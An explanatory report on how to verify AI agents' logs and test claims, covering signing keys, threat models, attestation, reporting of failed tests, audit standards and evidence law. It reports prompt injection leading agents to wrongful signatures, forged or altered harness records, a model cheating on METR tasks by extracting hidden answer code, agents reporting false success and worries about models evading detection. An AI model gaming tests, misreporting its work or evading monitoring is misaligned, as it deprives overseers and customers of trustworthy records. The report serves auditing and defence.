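Sambrook and Sovio tested agents that could ask a keystore to sign documents. Without further checks, instructions hidden in the material an agent read led to a wrongful signature in 18.1% of 144 trials. With all their checks in place, none of the attacks succeeded. The most reliable check requires the user to register the document's hash before the agent reads anything, and the system then refuses to sign any other document. If nobody knows the document's contents in advance, a person has to approve the signature.

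They also had a language model judge whether each request matched the user's instructions. The model approved the wrong file in all 60 trials where that file had a plausible name, so it is useful only as an extra filter.

The most reliable check, registering a hash in advance, can't be used for log entries because each entry reports something that hasn't happened yet. A hardware keystore therefore protects the log's key from theft, but the operator can still use the key to sign false entries at any time.

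The threat model must also state whose keys the checker accepts. Toraman describes an attack by someone who holds a different key that the checker trusts. Suppose the auditor trusts the keys of both the law firm's document agent and its billing agent. Whoever holds the billing key could delete entry 4 from the document agent's log, sign a checkpoint for the remaining three entries, and give the auditor the shortened log and a checkpoint that matches it. A list of which keys may sign for which agent prevents this.

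Such a list doesn't stop the firm from handing over a genuine but outdated checkpoint. Checkpoints in Toraman's format don't expire, so one taken before the agent wrote entry 4 would match the shortened log. The auditor should get the latest checkpoint directly from the outsider who holds it.

Some adversaries want to make an honest record look false. A rival could forge a checkpoint that lists five entries and accuse the firm of deleting one. Toraman requires a checker who can't authenticate a checkpoint to report the question of missing entries as unanswered, and forbids any finding against the log based on that checkpoint.

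### One log, three verdicts

Suppose an auditor receives the law firm's log of four entries from one morning. Every hash and signature verifies, and nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint. The firm claims that the person under suspicion could not have changed any entry without causing a check to fail, but whether the auditor should accept that claim depends on who the person is.

| Suspect | Verdict | Reason |
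|---|---|---|
| A burglar who reached the backup disk but never had the key | Supported | Any change to an entry would break its signature |
| An engineer who left last month and may have copied the key | Undecidable | The key was in an ordinary file, and the firm has no record of who opened it |
| The firm itself | Contradicted | It can rewrite an entry, recompute the chain and sign it again |

The auditor has the same log in all three cases and runs the same checks on it. In the engineer's case, the auditor can name the missing record, a log of access to the key. If the firm had kept the key in a hardware keystore, it could have ruled out a copied key, and the auditor would only have had to ask whether the engineer could still send requests to the keystore.

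The third verdict means that the firm could have changed an entry. The auditor cannot tell from this log whether it did. If the auditor had received a checkpoint at 10:07, when the log was complete, the evidence would support the firm's claim against all three suspects for any change after that time.

A vendor that calls this log "tamper-proof" is claiming that nobody could have changed it, but the firm could have, and it is unknown whether the engineer could have. "Tamper-evident against parties without the key" is a defensible description. It means only that a change by those parties would be detectable, and it prompts buyers to ask who has the key. Without an outside checkpoint, the description still needs an exception for entries removed from the end of the log.

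### Testing the assumptions

An assumption in a threat model is often a factual claim that can be tested. Dai and colleagues tested two of theirs, that a harness can't write to the outside log and that it can't reach the model without going through the logging proxy, the program that records traffic between the harness and the model.

The first assumption was false in their original setup. The part of the system that copied the harness's own record and the part that watched from outside used the same database account, which could add rows but not change or delete them. The harness inherited the login details, so it could have added rows that appeared to come from the outside observer. None of the five harnesses did this.

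The researchers then gave the two writers separate database roles, each able to add rows only under its own name. When they tried to add an observer's row from the harness's role, the database rejected it.

To test the second assumption, the researchers ran each harness in a closed network whose only exit led to the logging proxy. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs with GPT-5.5. This result alone is modest evidence, because it would be the same if the harnesses had never tried to connect. The researchers had already tested the same kind of confinement before an earlier experiment, in which they repeated the 28 runs with falsified aider records. Their direct requests to the model provider and the database failed, and a request through the proxy worked.

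An accident provided further evidence that the network was closed. In the first attempt at those 28 runs, aider's model software couldn't download a file of model settings and fell back to a much lower limit on reply length. Seven runs ended after a single call, and the researchers had to set the limit by hand and start again.

The researchers also had a language model attack the comparison between the two records. An adversary that knew the checks found a gap. The researchers closed it, and in a second round the repaired check caught all 50 attempts.

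The assumption that the operator is honest is much harder to test. The researchers were the operator, and the owner of their database could still remove its protections. The provider's matching copies of the model calls in these runs replace part of this assumption with evidence. A customer could ask a firm for the same tests: trying to write to the observer's log from the agent's machine, trying to reach the internet from there, and comparing the records with a copy that the firm doesn't hold.

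### What trusted hardware adds

None of these tests shows a customer that the firm runs the harness it claims to run. Some processors can provide evidence of this through remote attestation. The processor runs a program in an isolated area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Attestation then works in four steps:

1. The processor computes a hash of the program as it loads.
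2. The customer sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The processor signs the hash and the number with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
4. The customer verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the published program.

Attestation shows the customer which code the machine loaded. If Dai and colleagues had run their altered version of aider under attestation, its hash would have revealed the change. SWE-agent would have passed, even though the released version lost tool calls from its records, so somebody still has to read the published code to find such faults. Attestation also can't rule out that the firm ran a second, unattested agent from the same mail account.

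It can still improve the operator's row in the table. If the log's signing key exists only inside the isolated area, and the attested program never signs two versions of the same entry, the firm can't rewrite an entry and sign it again. The firm could still delete entries from the end of the log, so the auditor would also need an outside checkpoint.

Attestation depends on the processor's key staying secret. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that recovered attestation keys from Intel machines by connecting inexpensive equipment to a server's memory. Anyone with such a key can produce a valid attestation for code that never ran. The attack requires physical access to the server, and the chip makers exclude such attacks from their threat models.

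Attestation is therefore weak evidence when the operator keeps the servers in its own building. It is stronger when a cloud company with no stake in the claim hosts the servers, but the auditor must then also assume that company is honest.

### Can a company choose a threat model that it is sure to pass?

A company could list only the adversaries that its evidence can withstand. If the law firm named only burglars, its signed log would count as adequate. Requiring a written threat model doesn't prevent this, but it lets a customer see that the firm has left itself off the list, which the customer couldn't tell from the statement "our logs are verified".

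A better protection is for the party relying on the claim to choose the adversaries, starting with whoever would gain if the claim were false. If the claim is that a person approves every email, the firm belongs on the list because it made the claim and benefits when customers believe it. The customer and the firm should agree on the list before anyone reads the records, as they do with the decision rule.

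The auditor can also report the limits of the verdict. "Supported against outsiders, undecidable against the firm" is much harder to misuse than "supported". Dai and colleagues limit their own result in this way, writing that without a provider's copy, the outside log is only a consistency check under the operator's control.

Customers can also suspect too much collusion. If they assume that anyone might be colluding with anyone else, an audit can't settle any claim. A threat model can reasonably exclude an attack if somebody has tested it and found that it fails, or if the attackers would lose more than they could gain. For a routine email, an auditor can assume that outside counsel wouldn't falsify its mail server's records to help the law firm. She should drop that assumption if a client is suing both of them over the email.

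## How should limitations and failed tests be recorded?

A buyer can learn very little from a folder of 180 successful tests until she knows how many tests the vendor ran. The 180 might be all of them or the best 180 of 2,000. She also needs to know how many tests failed, which runs the tester left out, and why.

A vendor can get a perfect test record without faking any results if it repeats its tests and publishes only a batch with no failures. For example, a control that fails 5% of the time will pass 20 tests in a row about 36% of the time (0.95^20), so a vendor that runs batches of 20 will need fewer than three batches on average to get a clean one.

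### Three pass rates from one test

Suppose the law firm changes its mail gateway to refuse any external email with an attachment that no grant covers. To test the change, the firm plans 200 runs in which the agent tries to send such an email to a test mailbox.

| Result | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 180 | The gateway refused the email |
| Failed | 3 | The gateway delivered the email |
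| Crashed | 12 | The harness stopped before the agent tried to send anything |
| Undecided | 5 | A full disk lost the gateway's log and the contents of the test mailbox |

The firm can report any of three pass rates:

```
180 / 200 = 90.0%   of the runs it planned
180 / 188 = 95.7%   of the runs that did not crash
180 / 183 = 98.4%   of the runs that gave a verdict
```

All three figures are correct, and a sales brochure will probably use the last. That figure is a fair estimate of how well the gateway works only if the 17 missing runs would have gone like the other 183. This is plausible for the crashes, because the harness stopped before the gateway had anything to do, but less plausible for the five undecided runs. If large attachments filled the disk, and the gateway also handles large attachments badly, those five runs are more likely than the others to include failures.

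The firm can also give limits on the pass rate that need no assumption about the 17 missing runs. The rate is 90% if all of them would have failed and 98.5% (197 out of 200) if all would have passed.

Leaving runs out is much easier to defend if the tester decides to do so before seeing the results. Dai and colleagues registered three language models as readers of agents' records for one experiment but reported on only two. They disclosed that they had withdrawn the third model before reading its answers.

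A tester can also get the denominator wrong by accident. When Dai and colleagues first counted misleading records among their main runs, they used an out-of-date list that omitted ten SWE-agent runs and included seven Cline attempts they had since replaced. They found two misleading records using that list and four using the correct list of 140 runs. Publishing the list of runs along with the total lets others catch this kind of mistake.

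### What zero failures in 84 trials allows

When the comparison with an outside log raised no false alarms on 84 clean records, the true false-alarm rate could still have been about 3.5%. The calculation starts from the chance of a clean result. If each trial has a probability p of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance that none of the 84 goes wrong is (1 − p)^84. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

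```
(1 − p)^84 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/84) ≈ 0.035
```

If the true failure rate were higher than this bound, fewer than one in twenty tests of this length would have had no failures. The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. To bring it below 1%, a tester needs 299 trials without a failure.

The 84 trials were probably not independent, because three harnesses each ran the same 14 tasks twice. If the two runs of a task in the same harness always gave the same result, there would be only 42 independent trials, and the bound would rise to 6.9%. If the result depended on the task alone, there would be 14 independent trials and a bound of 19%. The right bound is probably between 3.5% and 19%, but a reader can work this out only if the report explains how the trials were related.

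In report AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses a similar problem with a statistical model that also estimates how hard each test item is. NIST tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

No statistical model can make short programming tasks representative of a law firm's email, however, so the bound doesn't apply there.

### When a run doesn't pass

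"Not passed" can mean four different things, and each calls for a different response.

| Kind | In the gateway test | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| The control failed | The gateway delivered three emails it should have refused | Repair the gateway |
| The test was invalid | The harness crashed in 12 runs | Repair the test, run it again and report both attempts |
| The evidence was lost | A full disk destroyed the records of five runs | Repair the record-keeping |
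| Nobody tested the point | No run tried to send email through a webmail site | Test it, or say that the result doesn't cover it |

The last kind is easy to overlook, since no run exists to count.

An operator could make its results look better by calling failed tests invalid. It should therefore write down in advance what makes a test invalid, and have a program or a person who hasn't seen the outcome apply the rule.

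Dai and colleagues had to distinguish a failed control from an invalid test in the experiment where a small program changed failing test results into passing ones. They had predicted that their exit-code check would catch the false result in all 14 runs. It caught all 11 false results, but the other three runs had no failing result to change. They recorded that the prediction was wrong as written but held in every run that produced a false result. Readers can therefore tell that the check never failed but was tested fewer times than planned.

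They also predicted that their check would find at least 90% of the entries removed from the records of opencode, a coding harness. Their registered script found three of eight because it couldn't read text as opencode's database stores it. After they decoded the database, the check found all eight. They rightly recorded the prediction as missed, because an auditor using the registered script would have missed five omissions. But their main text reports that the checks found 52 of 56 alterations in the later runs with Cline and opencode, which is possible only with the decoded database. With the registered script, the total would have been 47.

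### Four ways for evidence to be absent

An auditor who calls a claim undecidable has to name the missing record, and it helps to say how the evidence is missing. Toraman's draft on receipts for agents' actions requires software that checks receipts to distinguish four results.

| Result | Meaning | Example from the law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Not claimed | The party that produced the record made no claim on the point | The harness's receipt contains nothing about whether counsel read the email |
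| Not provided | A claim may exist, but the checker hasn't received acceptable evidence for it | The firm says that the manager approved a payment but hasn't produced the grant |
| Not applicable | The point doesn't arise for this action | Policy P-7 requires no grant for an email without an attachment |
| Indeterminate | The checker has evidence, but it doesn't settle the question | The gateway logged a delivery from a mail account that several people may use |

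The firm may be able to resolve a "not provided" result the same afternoon by finding the grant. An "indeterminate" result may require the firm to change what the gateway records, which helps only with future emails.

"Not applicable" needs the most scrutiny because it removes a case from the denominator of the pass rate. An operator that wants a higher rate has a reason to overuse the label, so the policy should specify which actions are exempt before anyone counts them.

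Toraman adds a rule that is useful well beyond receipts, which is that a finding should identify the object that failed and not attribute the failure to a different one. Suppose the auditor's software can't open the authorization server's log. The finding should be just that. Reporting that the firm had sent emails without approval would turn a problem with one file into an accusation against the firm. For the same reason, the five undecided runs in the gateway test count against the firm's record-keeping and not against the gateway. Toraman reports two places where an implementation already in use breaks this rule.

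The rule can make good records look worse than they are. In July 2026, an independent test compared records from different parties and included a positive control, a case known to be a match. The software returned "indeterminate" because it had no reference values for the method used to produce one record's fingerprint. Toraman defends this result on the grounds that if the software accepted a known match without being able to check it, nobody could trust its other answers either.

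### Writing the predictions down first

Preregistration means writing down the rules of a test and the expected results before running it. Dai and colleagues registered 59 predictions for their later experiments. Of these, 45 held, one held in part, 11 missed, and two could not be assessed. They list every miss with the prediction, the result and where the paper discusses it. The list also includes four predictions from earlier experiments that did not fully hold.

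The researchers expected false test results to leave the code broken in at least half of 14 runs, but this happened in only two, which was too few to assess two other predictions. In another experiment, they expected their checks to find at least 90% of the invented entries in a set of unfamiliar records, but the checks found 29 of 34, or 85%.

Anyone can raise a score such as 45 out of 59 by predicting the obvious, so it isn't a grade for the study. The register is useful because it separates the results the researchers expected from the ones they explained afterwards. But they wrote the register themselves, so a sceptical reader would look for an outside timestamp on the entries, as with an operator's log.

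Registration also makes it harder to lower a standard after missing it. Before auditing sixteen agent frameworks on ten properties, Dai and colleagues decided that people would have to agree with the language model's verdicts at least 80% of the time. The people agreed on 26 of 33, or 79%, one short of the standard. The researchers kept to the standard and based no claims on nine of the ten properties.

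A difference of one verdict means little statistically, because with only 33 verdicts the true agreement could be anywhere from 62% to 89%. But a threshold no longer works as a test if researchers move it when a result falls just below it.

They also disclosed a weaker result. Their check compares agents' records with an outside log and exempts some of the text that harnesses add. It raised false alarms on 37 of 115 clean records when it used only the exemptions they had named beforehand. It raised one false alarm with the full list, part of which they wrote after reading those records.

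Most of the 37 came from the last tool output of a run, which the outside log never contains, so the new exemptions were reasonable. But the figure of one in 115 is too favorable, because the researchers had fitted the rules to the records. They published both figures, then ran the check on 84 new records with all the rules set in advance. Testing on new records this way is the best remedy when someone has adjusted a rule after seeing the results.

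### One test with three results

A scoring rule can affect a result more than the thing being measured does. METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time.

The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR reported what the horizon would be under three ways of scoring such attempts:

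| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

Leaving out an attempt can affect the result even when it seems neutral. Here, it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful to METR for estimating the horizon. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

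The best way to score cheating depends on the purpose. A customer who wants honest work should count it as failure. Someone measuring what the model can do learns little from a run in which it cheated, because it might also have been able to solve the task properly. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. If it had published only its standard result, 11.3 hours, readers could not have told how much that figure depended on the scoring.

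At the top of the post, METR also discloses the limitation that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. It tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Why one overall score isn't enough

Zhao's example of CatchBench, the benchmark for spotting agents with more privileges than they need, shows how an average can hide most of what a buyer wants to know. The table compares a set of rules based on security guidance with simply flagging every configuration.

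| Source of configurations | Rules (F1) | Flag everything (F1) | Difference | Share with too many privileges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crewai | 0.448 | 0.388 | +0.060 | 24% |
| n8n | 0.411 | 0.154 | +0.257 | 8% |
| mcp | 0.644 | 0.654 | −0.010 | 49% |
| injecagent | 0.961 | 0.750 | +0.211 | 60% |
| sweagent | 0.570 | 0.574 | −0.004 | 40% |
| synthetic | 0.842 | 0.763 | +0.079 | 62% |
| Overall | 0.654 | 0.601 | +0.053 | 43% |

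The last column follows from the trivial method's score. F1 combines recall, the share of real problems that a method flags, with precision, the share of its flags that are right. A method that flags everything has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share s of configurations that really have too many privileges. Its score is therefore:

```
F1 = 2s / (1 + s)
```

Flagging everything scores 0.763 on the synthetic source because most of those configurations have the problem, and only 0.154 on n8n because few do.

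The rules score lowest on n8n, but they improve on the trivial method more there than on any other source. On mcp and sweagent, they score higher but do no better than the trivial method. The scores alone would therefore mislead a buyer about where the rules help. The overall score also mixes four different ways of deciding which configurations count as over-privileged, so it is unclear what it measures.

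The overall result of the law firm's gateway test could hide the same kind of variation. Suppose 20 of the 200 runs used large attachments, including all three failures and all five undecided runs. The gateway would then have refused the attachment in all 168 small-attachment runs that reached it, but in only 12 of the 15 large-attachment runs with a verdict. The overall rate of 98.4% would not help a client who mostly sends large files.

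### What the standards require

NIST published several relevant drafts in 2026, but they are weaker on failed tests than the examples above. The draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) lists the limitations of evaluations among the things that documentation can communicate. However, its template for models requires only enough information to identify the model. The evaluation field is optional, so a document could follow the template without mentioning any tests.

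The draft also covers only datasets and models. It leaves whole AI systems to future work because documentation practices for them are less mature. The gateway and its approval rule would be outside its scope.

The draft lets anyone write a profile, which is a set of additional requirements for a particular use. Its own default profile is more detailed than the basic template. A profile can make an optional field compulsory, so an association of buyers could write one that requires the evaluation field, with subfields for attempts, exclusions and failures.

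NIST's draft AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), offers a four-stage method that organisations can use to build tests for their own purposes, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Marks's *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (2026) describes the last stage, in which the evaluator questions the results and asks what the tests left out. This stage would be a good place to require the counts.

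All of these are voluntary drafts. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announces a third draft, on automated benchmarks, acknowledges that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge.

Older fields have firmer rules for reporting tests. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a test report to list any deviations and exclusions from the method and to state that the results apply only to the items tested. A laboratory that declares an item meets a specification must also identify the decision rule it used. An operator can report its agent tests in the same way without being an accredited laboratory.

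### Does disclosure help attackers or punish honesty?

Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that evaluation results that help a buyer judge a product can also help someone misuse it. If the law firm published the exact file size at which its gateway stops checking for grants, an agent or a dishonest employee could immediately use that information to avoid the check.

But an attacker gains little from learning that three runs out of 183 failed. The firm can publish the counts and the general kind of failure immediately, give the details to its auditor, and publish those details once it has repaired the gateway. Until then, it should say that it is withholding details and who has seen them. Otherwise readers can't tell whether it is withholding them for security or out of embarrassment.

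Dai and colleagues reported a gap that a language model found when it attacked their check. None of its 65 attempts with newly written text succeeded, but all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the record did. They also reported that a one-line repair closed the gap, but that the repaired check raised two false alarms on 21 clean records, where the original had raised none. Publishing these details can help forgers, but it can also help auditors who would otherwise have trusted the original check.

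The other objection is that honest vendors will lose sales. If one vendor reports three failures and a competitor reports a perfect score, the buyer will choose the competitor.

A vendor that reports its failures often has better evidence than a competitor that reports none. Three failures in 183 trials give an upper 95% bound of about 4.2% on the failure rate, while a competitor that passed 20 tests out of 20 has a bound of 14%. Counting all 17 of the first vendor's missing runs as failures would raise its bound to about 14% as well. A buyer can make this comparison only if both vendors report how many tests they attempted, so she should ask all bidders for the same fields and count a missing number of attempts against the bid.

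OpenAI told METR about incidents in which its models cheated or concealed what they had done. METR said it was reassuring that OpenAI could detect and report these incidents. It added that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer, since those models might have learned to avoid detection.

This protects honest companies, but it can go too far. METR published that view on 26 June 2026. The attack on Hugging Face, in which GPT-5.6 Sol took part, began within two weeks, and OpenAI did not discover suspicious activity until several days after the attack had ended. A company's willingness to report the incidents it found is weak evidence that it finds the serious ones. A count of incidents is more informative if the company also reports how much it searched and how many planted violations the search caught.

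### A reporting template

The following template has ten fields, with entries for the law firm's gateway test.

| Field | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | What the test examined, with its version, and the claim it is meant to support | Gateway grant check, version 1: "The gateway refuses attachments that no grant covers" |
| Adversary | Whose behaviour the test imitates | An agent that sends without a grant; not a firm that alters its own gateway |
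| Plan | Number of runs, pass criterion and date fixed, with a copy held by an outsider | 200 runs, including 20 with large attachments; sent to the auditor before the first run |
| Outcomes | Every run started, including earlier batches and repeats | 180 passed, 3 failed, 12 invalid, 5 undecided; no earlier batches or repeats |
| Exclusions | The rule, when the tester wrote it and who applied it | Crashes before the agent tried to send; rule written in advance and applied by a program |
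| Rates and bounds | Every reasonable denominator, and an upper bound on failures | 90.0%, 95.7% or 98.4% passed; failure rate up to about 4.2% among runs with a verdict, if they were independent |
| Breakdown and baseline | Results for each important group, and for a trivial alternative | Small attachments 168 of 168; large attachments 12 of 15; with the check switched off, the gateway refused none of 10 |
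| Gaps | Evidence that is missing, and why; points that nobody tested | Records of five runs not provided because a full disk lost them; webmail and encrypted files untested |
| Later changes | Anything the tester changed after seeing results, with the figures before and after | None |
| Withheld | What the report leaves out, the reason, who has seen it, and who could remove text | The exact file size at which the check fails, until repair; the auditor has it; the firm's lawyers reviewed the text but removed nothing else |

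The firm should fill in the first three fields and the exclusion rule before the first run. It should also give a specific reason for each gap. A buyer who reads "we did not test webmail" knows which route to ask about, while "no test is perfect" applies to every report.

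## What do auditors, courts and regulators accept as evidence?

Suppose a client sues the law firm over the document the firm's agent emailed to a press address in March. An auditor would ask whether the agent's log and other records are enough to reach a conclusion about policy P-7. A judge would ask whether the log is admissible and, if so, how much weight it deserves. A regulator would ask whether the firm kept the records the law requires, and the firm can meet that requirement with a log that is poor evidence of what the agent did.

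### Are the firm's criteria suitable?

ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance work on matters other than past financial statements. Zhao defines an auditable claim using two of the standard's preconditions, suitable criteria and obtainable evidence. The standard lists five qualities that make criteria suitable, and P-7 meets some of them better than others.

| Quality | What the auditor asks | P-7 |
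|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the criteria help readers of the report make their decisions? | Yes. Clients care who receives their documents |
| Completeness | Do they leave out anything that could change those decisions? | Partly. P-7 ignores emails without attachments, which can also contain secrets |
| Reliability | Would two auditors reach similar results? | Yes. A recipient and a hash either match the grant or don't |
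| Neutrality | Are they free from bias? | Doubtful until someone checks. The firm wrote P-7 and could have chosen rules its agent already met |
| Understandability | Can readers tell what the auditor tested? | Only if the firm publishes the policy with the result |

The auditor should check that the evidence can be obtained before she accepts the work. If the firm has already deleted its delivery log for March, she should say so then, while the firm can still choose a later month.

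### Which log should the auditor sample from?

ISA 315's distinction between occurrence and completeness also affects where an auditor starts. To test whether recorded sales happened, she picks entries in the ledger and looks for the delivery notes. She works in the other direction, from delivery notes to ledger entries, to test whether the ledger includes every sale.

If an auditor draws 50 entries from an agent's log and finds all 50 in the gateway's log, she has good evidence that the logged emails went out. She has no evidence about unlogged emails, because her sample could not have included any. To test for those, she has to draw the sample from the gateway's log and look for each email in the agent's log. This is usually the more important test, since an operator gains more by leaving out a violation than by inventing a compliant email.

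ISA 500, the standard on audit evidence, generally treats evidence as more reliable when it comes from an independent source outside the audited entity. Outsiders usually have less reason to favour the entity, and the entity can't edit their files. For the March emails, a reply from outside counsel's mail administrator would therefore normally rank above the gateway's log, which would rank above the agent's own log.

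The ranking has exceptions, because an outsider may be badly informed or have an interest in the result. Under the standard, internal records also count for more when the controls over them work well, so it matters that a separate team runs the firm's gateway.

Auditors who ask an outsider for confirmation are supposed to send the request and receive the answer themselves. An email from outside counsel is weaker evidence if the audited firm forwards it than if counsel sends it directly to the auditor, because the firm could have altered it.

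### Limited and reasonable assurance

An auditor can provide reasonable or limited assurance, neither of which is a guarantee. In a reasonable assurance engagement, she does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states a positive opinion, for example that the agent complied with P-7 in March "in all material respects". In a limited assurance engagement, she does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports that nothing has come to her attention to suggest that the agent failed to comply.

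In a limited assurance report, the auditor concludes only that nothing came to her attention to suggest the claim is wrong. This wording can mislead when the records are incomplete. An auditor who reads only the agent's log won't see an email that was never logged, so she could truthfully give this conclusion about an agent that behaved badly. Buyers should read the report's list of procedures before its conclusion.

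Auditors can give a positive opinion despite some violations, because they may tolerate misstatements that aren't material. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the reader's decisions. Under Zhao's rule, by contrast, a single unapproved email contradicts the claim. Zhao states that these verdicts aren't assurance opinions and that the method doesn't address materiality, sampling or the auditor's own independence. One breach in 400 emails might look immaterial, but if it sent a client's document to the press, it would probably be material because of its nature. A buyer who needs every email to comply should ask for the list of exceptions as well as the opinion.

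The two approaches are more similar when records are missing. If the authorization server's log is lost, an auditor has to qualify her conclusion or decline to give one, which roughly corresponds to what Zhao calls "undecidable".

Many software vendors offer buyers a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines the vendor's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. A Type 1 report on the firm's approval step is more trustworthy than a screenshot of the settings page, but neither shows what the agent sent in March.

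### Authentic records can be false

US courts treat authenticity and truth as separate questions. To authenticate a log, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the log is what the party claims. A genuine log with a false entry passes this test. Four of the Federal Rules of Evidence are especially relevant to an agent's log.

| Rule | What it allows | What remains open |
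|---|---|---|
| 803(6), business records | A party can use a record made around the time of the event, by or from someone with knowledge, as a regular practice of the business | The other side can show that the source or method is untrustworthy |
| 901(b)(9), processes and systems | A party can authenticate output by describing the system and showing that it produces an accurate result | Whether this particular output is right |
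| 902(13), machine-generated records | A qualified person's written certificate can replace live testimony about authenticity | Whether the information is reliable |
| 902(14), copied data | A qualified person can certify that a copy matches the original, usually by comparing hashes | Whether the original was true |

Rule 902(14) fits a signed log well because it calls for a matching hash. But a certificate under that rule shows only that the court has a faithful copy. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, makes a similar point in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) about Rule 902(13), which covers authenticity but doesn't assure reliability.

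Rule 901(b)(9) blurs the distinction between authentication and reliability, because authentication under the rule includes showing an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses this criticism of the rule's wording. The committee's reporter has warned that abolishing the rule could make it harder to authenticate simple machine output.

### Why the hearsay rule may not catch a machine

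The hearsay rule generally keeps out statements made outside court when a party offers them to prove what they assert, mainly because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker. Under the federal rules, only a person can make a "statement". In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that map coordinates generated automatically by Google Earth weren't hearsay, though a label typed by a person would have been.

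The committee reaches the same result for AI. According to Furman, the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply because cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

A clerk's note saying "I emailed the summary to counsel" faces a hearsay objection, but the same sentence written by an agent without any human input may not, because no person made the statement. The lack of a human author is no reason to think the sentence is true. Agents often report success when they have failed, as Advani found by comparing their reports with the state of the systems.

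An agent's log usually mixes machine output with human statements, such as the lawyer's instruction or a manager's note explaining an approval. A court may have to consider the two separately. When the firm's employees make statements about their work, the client can generally use those statements against the firm. To use them in its own favour, the firm would have to rely on an exception, such as the one for business records. This roughly matches Zhao's finding that an operator's log can contradict the operator's claim but can't support it on its own.

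The business records rule also favours logs that the harness writes routinely. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as a record of its regular business, because the report was mainly useful for litigation. An explanation the firm prepares after its client complains could meet the same objection.

### Proposed Rule 707

Expert witnesses in federal courts have to show that they used sufficient data and reliable methods. In August 2025, the judiciary published for comment a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same tests to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert if it amounted to an expert's opinion.

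Some commenters argued that courts had no real problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It redrafted the text to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of anything "machine-generated", to require an expert in all but exceptional circumstances, and to require notice to the other side.

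Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 still seems far from taking effect. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it was more than three years away. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), experts at the committee's October meeting struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) was reporting that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules.

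Even if the judiciary adopted Rule 707, it wouldn't affect most of an agent's log, because an entry recording an email's recipient and time isn't an expert opinion. The rule would matter much more if the firm had a language model read the log and offered as evidence the model's conclusion that none of the March emails broke P-7. Under the redraft, the firm would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the model had reached that conclusion reliably. Under the draft's explanatory note, courts should also consider what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators have tested it. A firm that relied on an AI reviewer would have to address Dai and colleagues' results, in which the model with the fewest false alarms missed half of the altered records.

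The committee is also keeping a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. A party alleging that generative AI had fabricated an item would first have to present evidence of this. The party offering the item would then have to prove that it was more likely than not authentic. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with such a challenge, so the committee has seen little need for the rule so far. The rule also would not cover the simplest way to falsify an agent's log, which is to insert a false entry with a few lines of ordinary code, because this involves no generative AI.

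### What a presumption cost the subpostmasters

Subpostmasters run local post offices in the UK. From 1999, the Post Office had them keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often blamed the subpostmaster. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon evidence.

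English law once required a party using a computer record as evidence to show that the computer had worked properly, or that any fault had not affected the record's accuracy. This rule was section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing it. Law Gazette reports that the Post Office wanted the repeal. The concern was that prosecutions could fail on technical requirements alone.

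Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant shows the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on the record must then prove that it was working correctly.

Subpostmasters would have struggled to find such evidence because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Subpostmasters accused of stealing therefore had to find faults in a record that the Post Office's supplier could change. Parliament quashed convictions in bulk through an Act that came into force on 24 May 2024.

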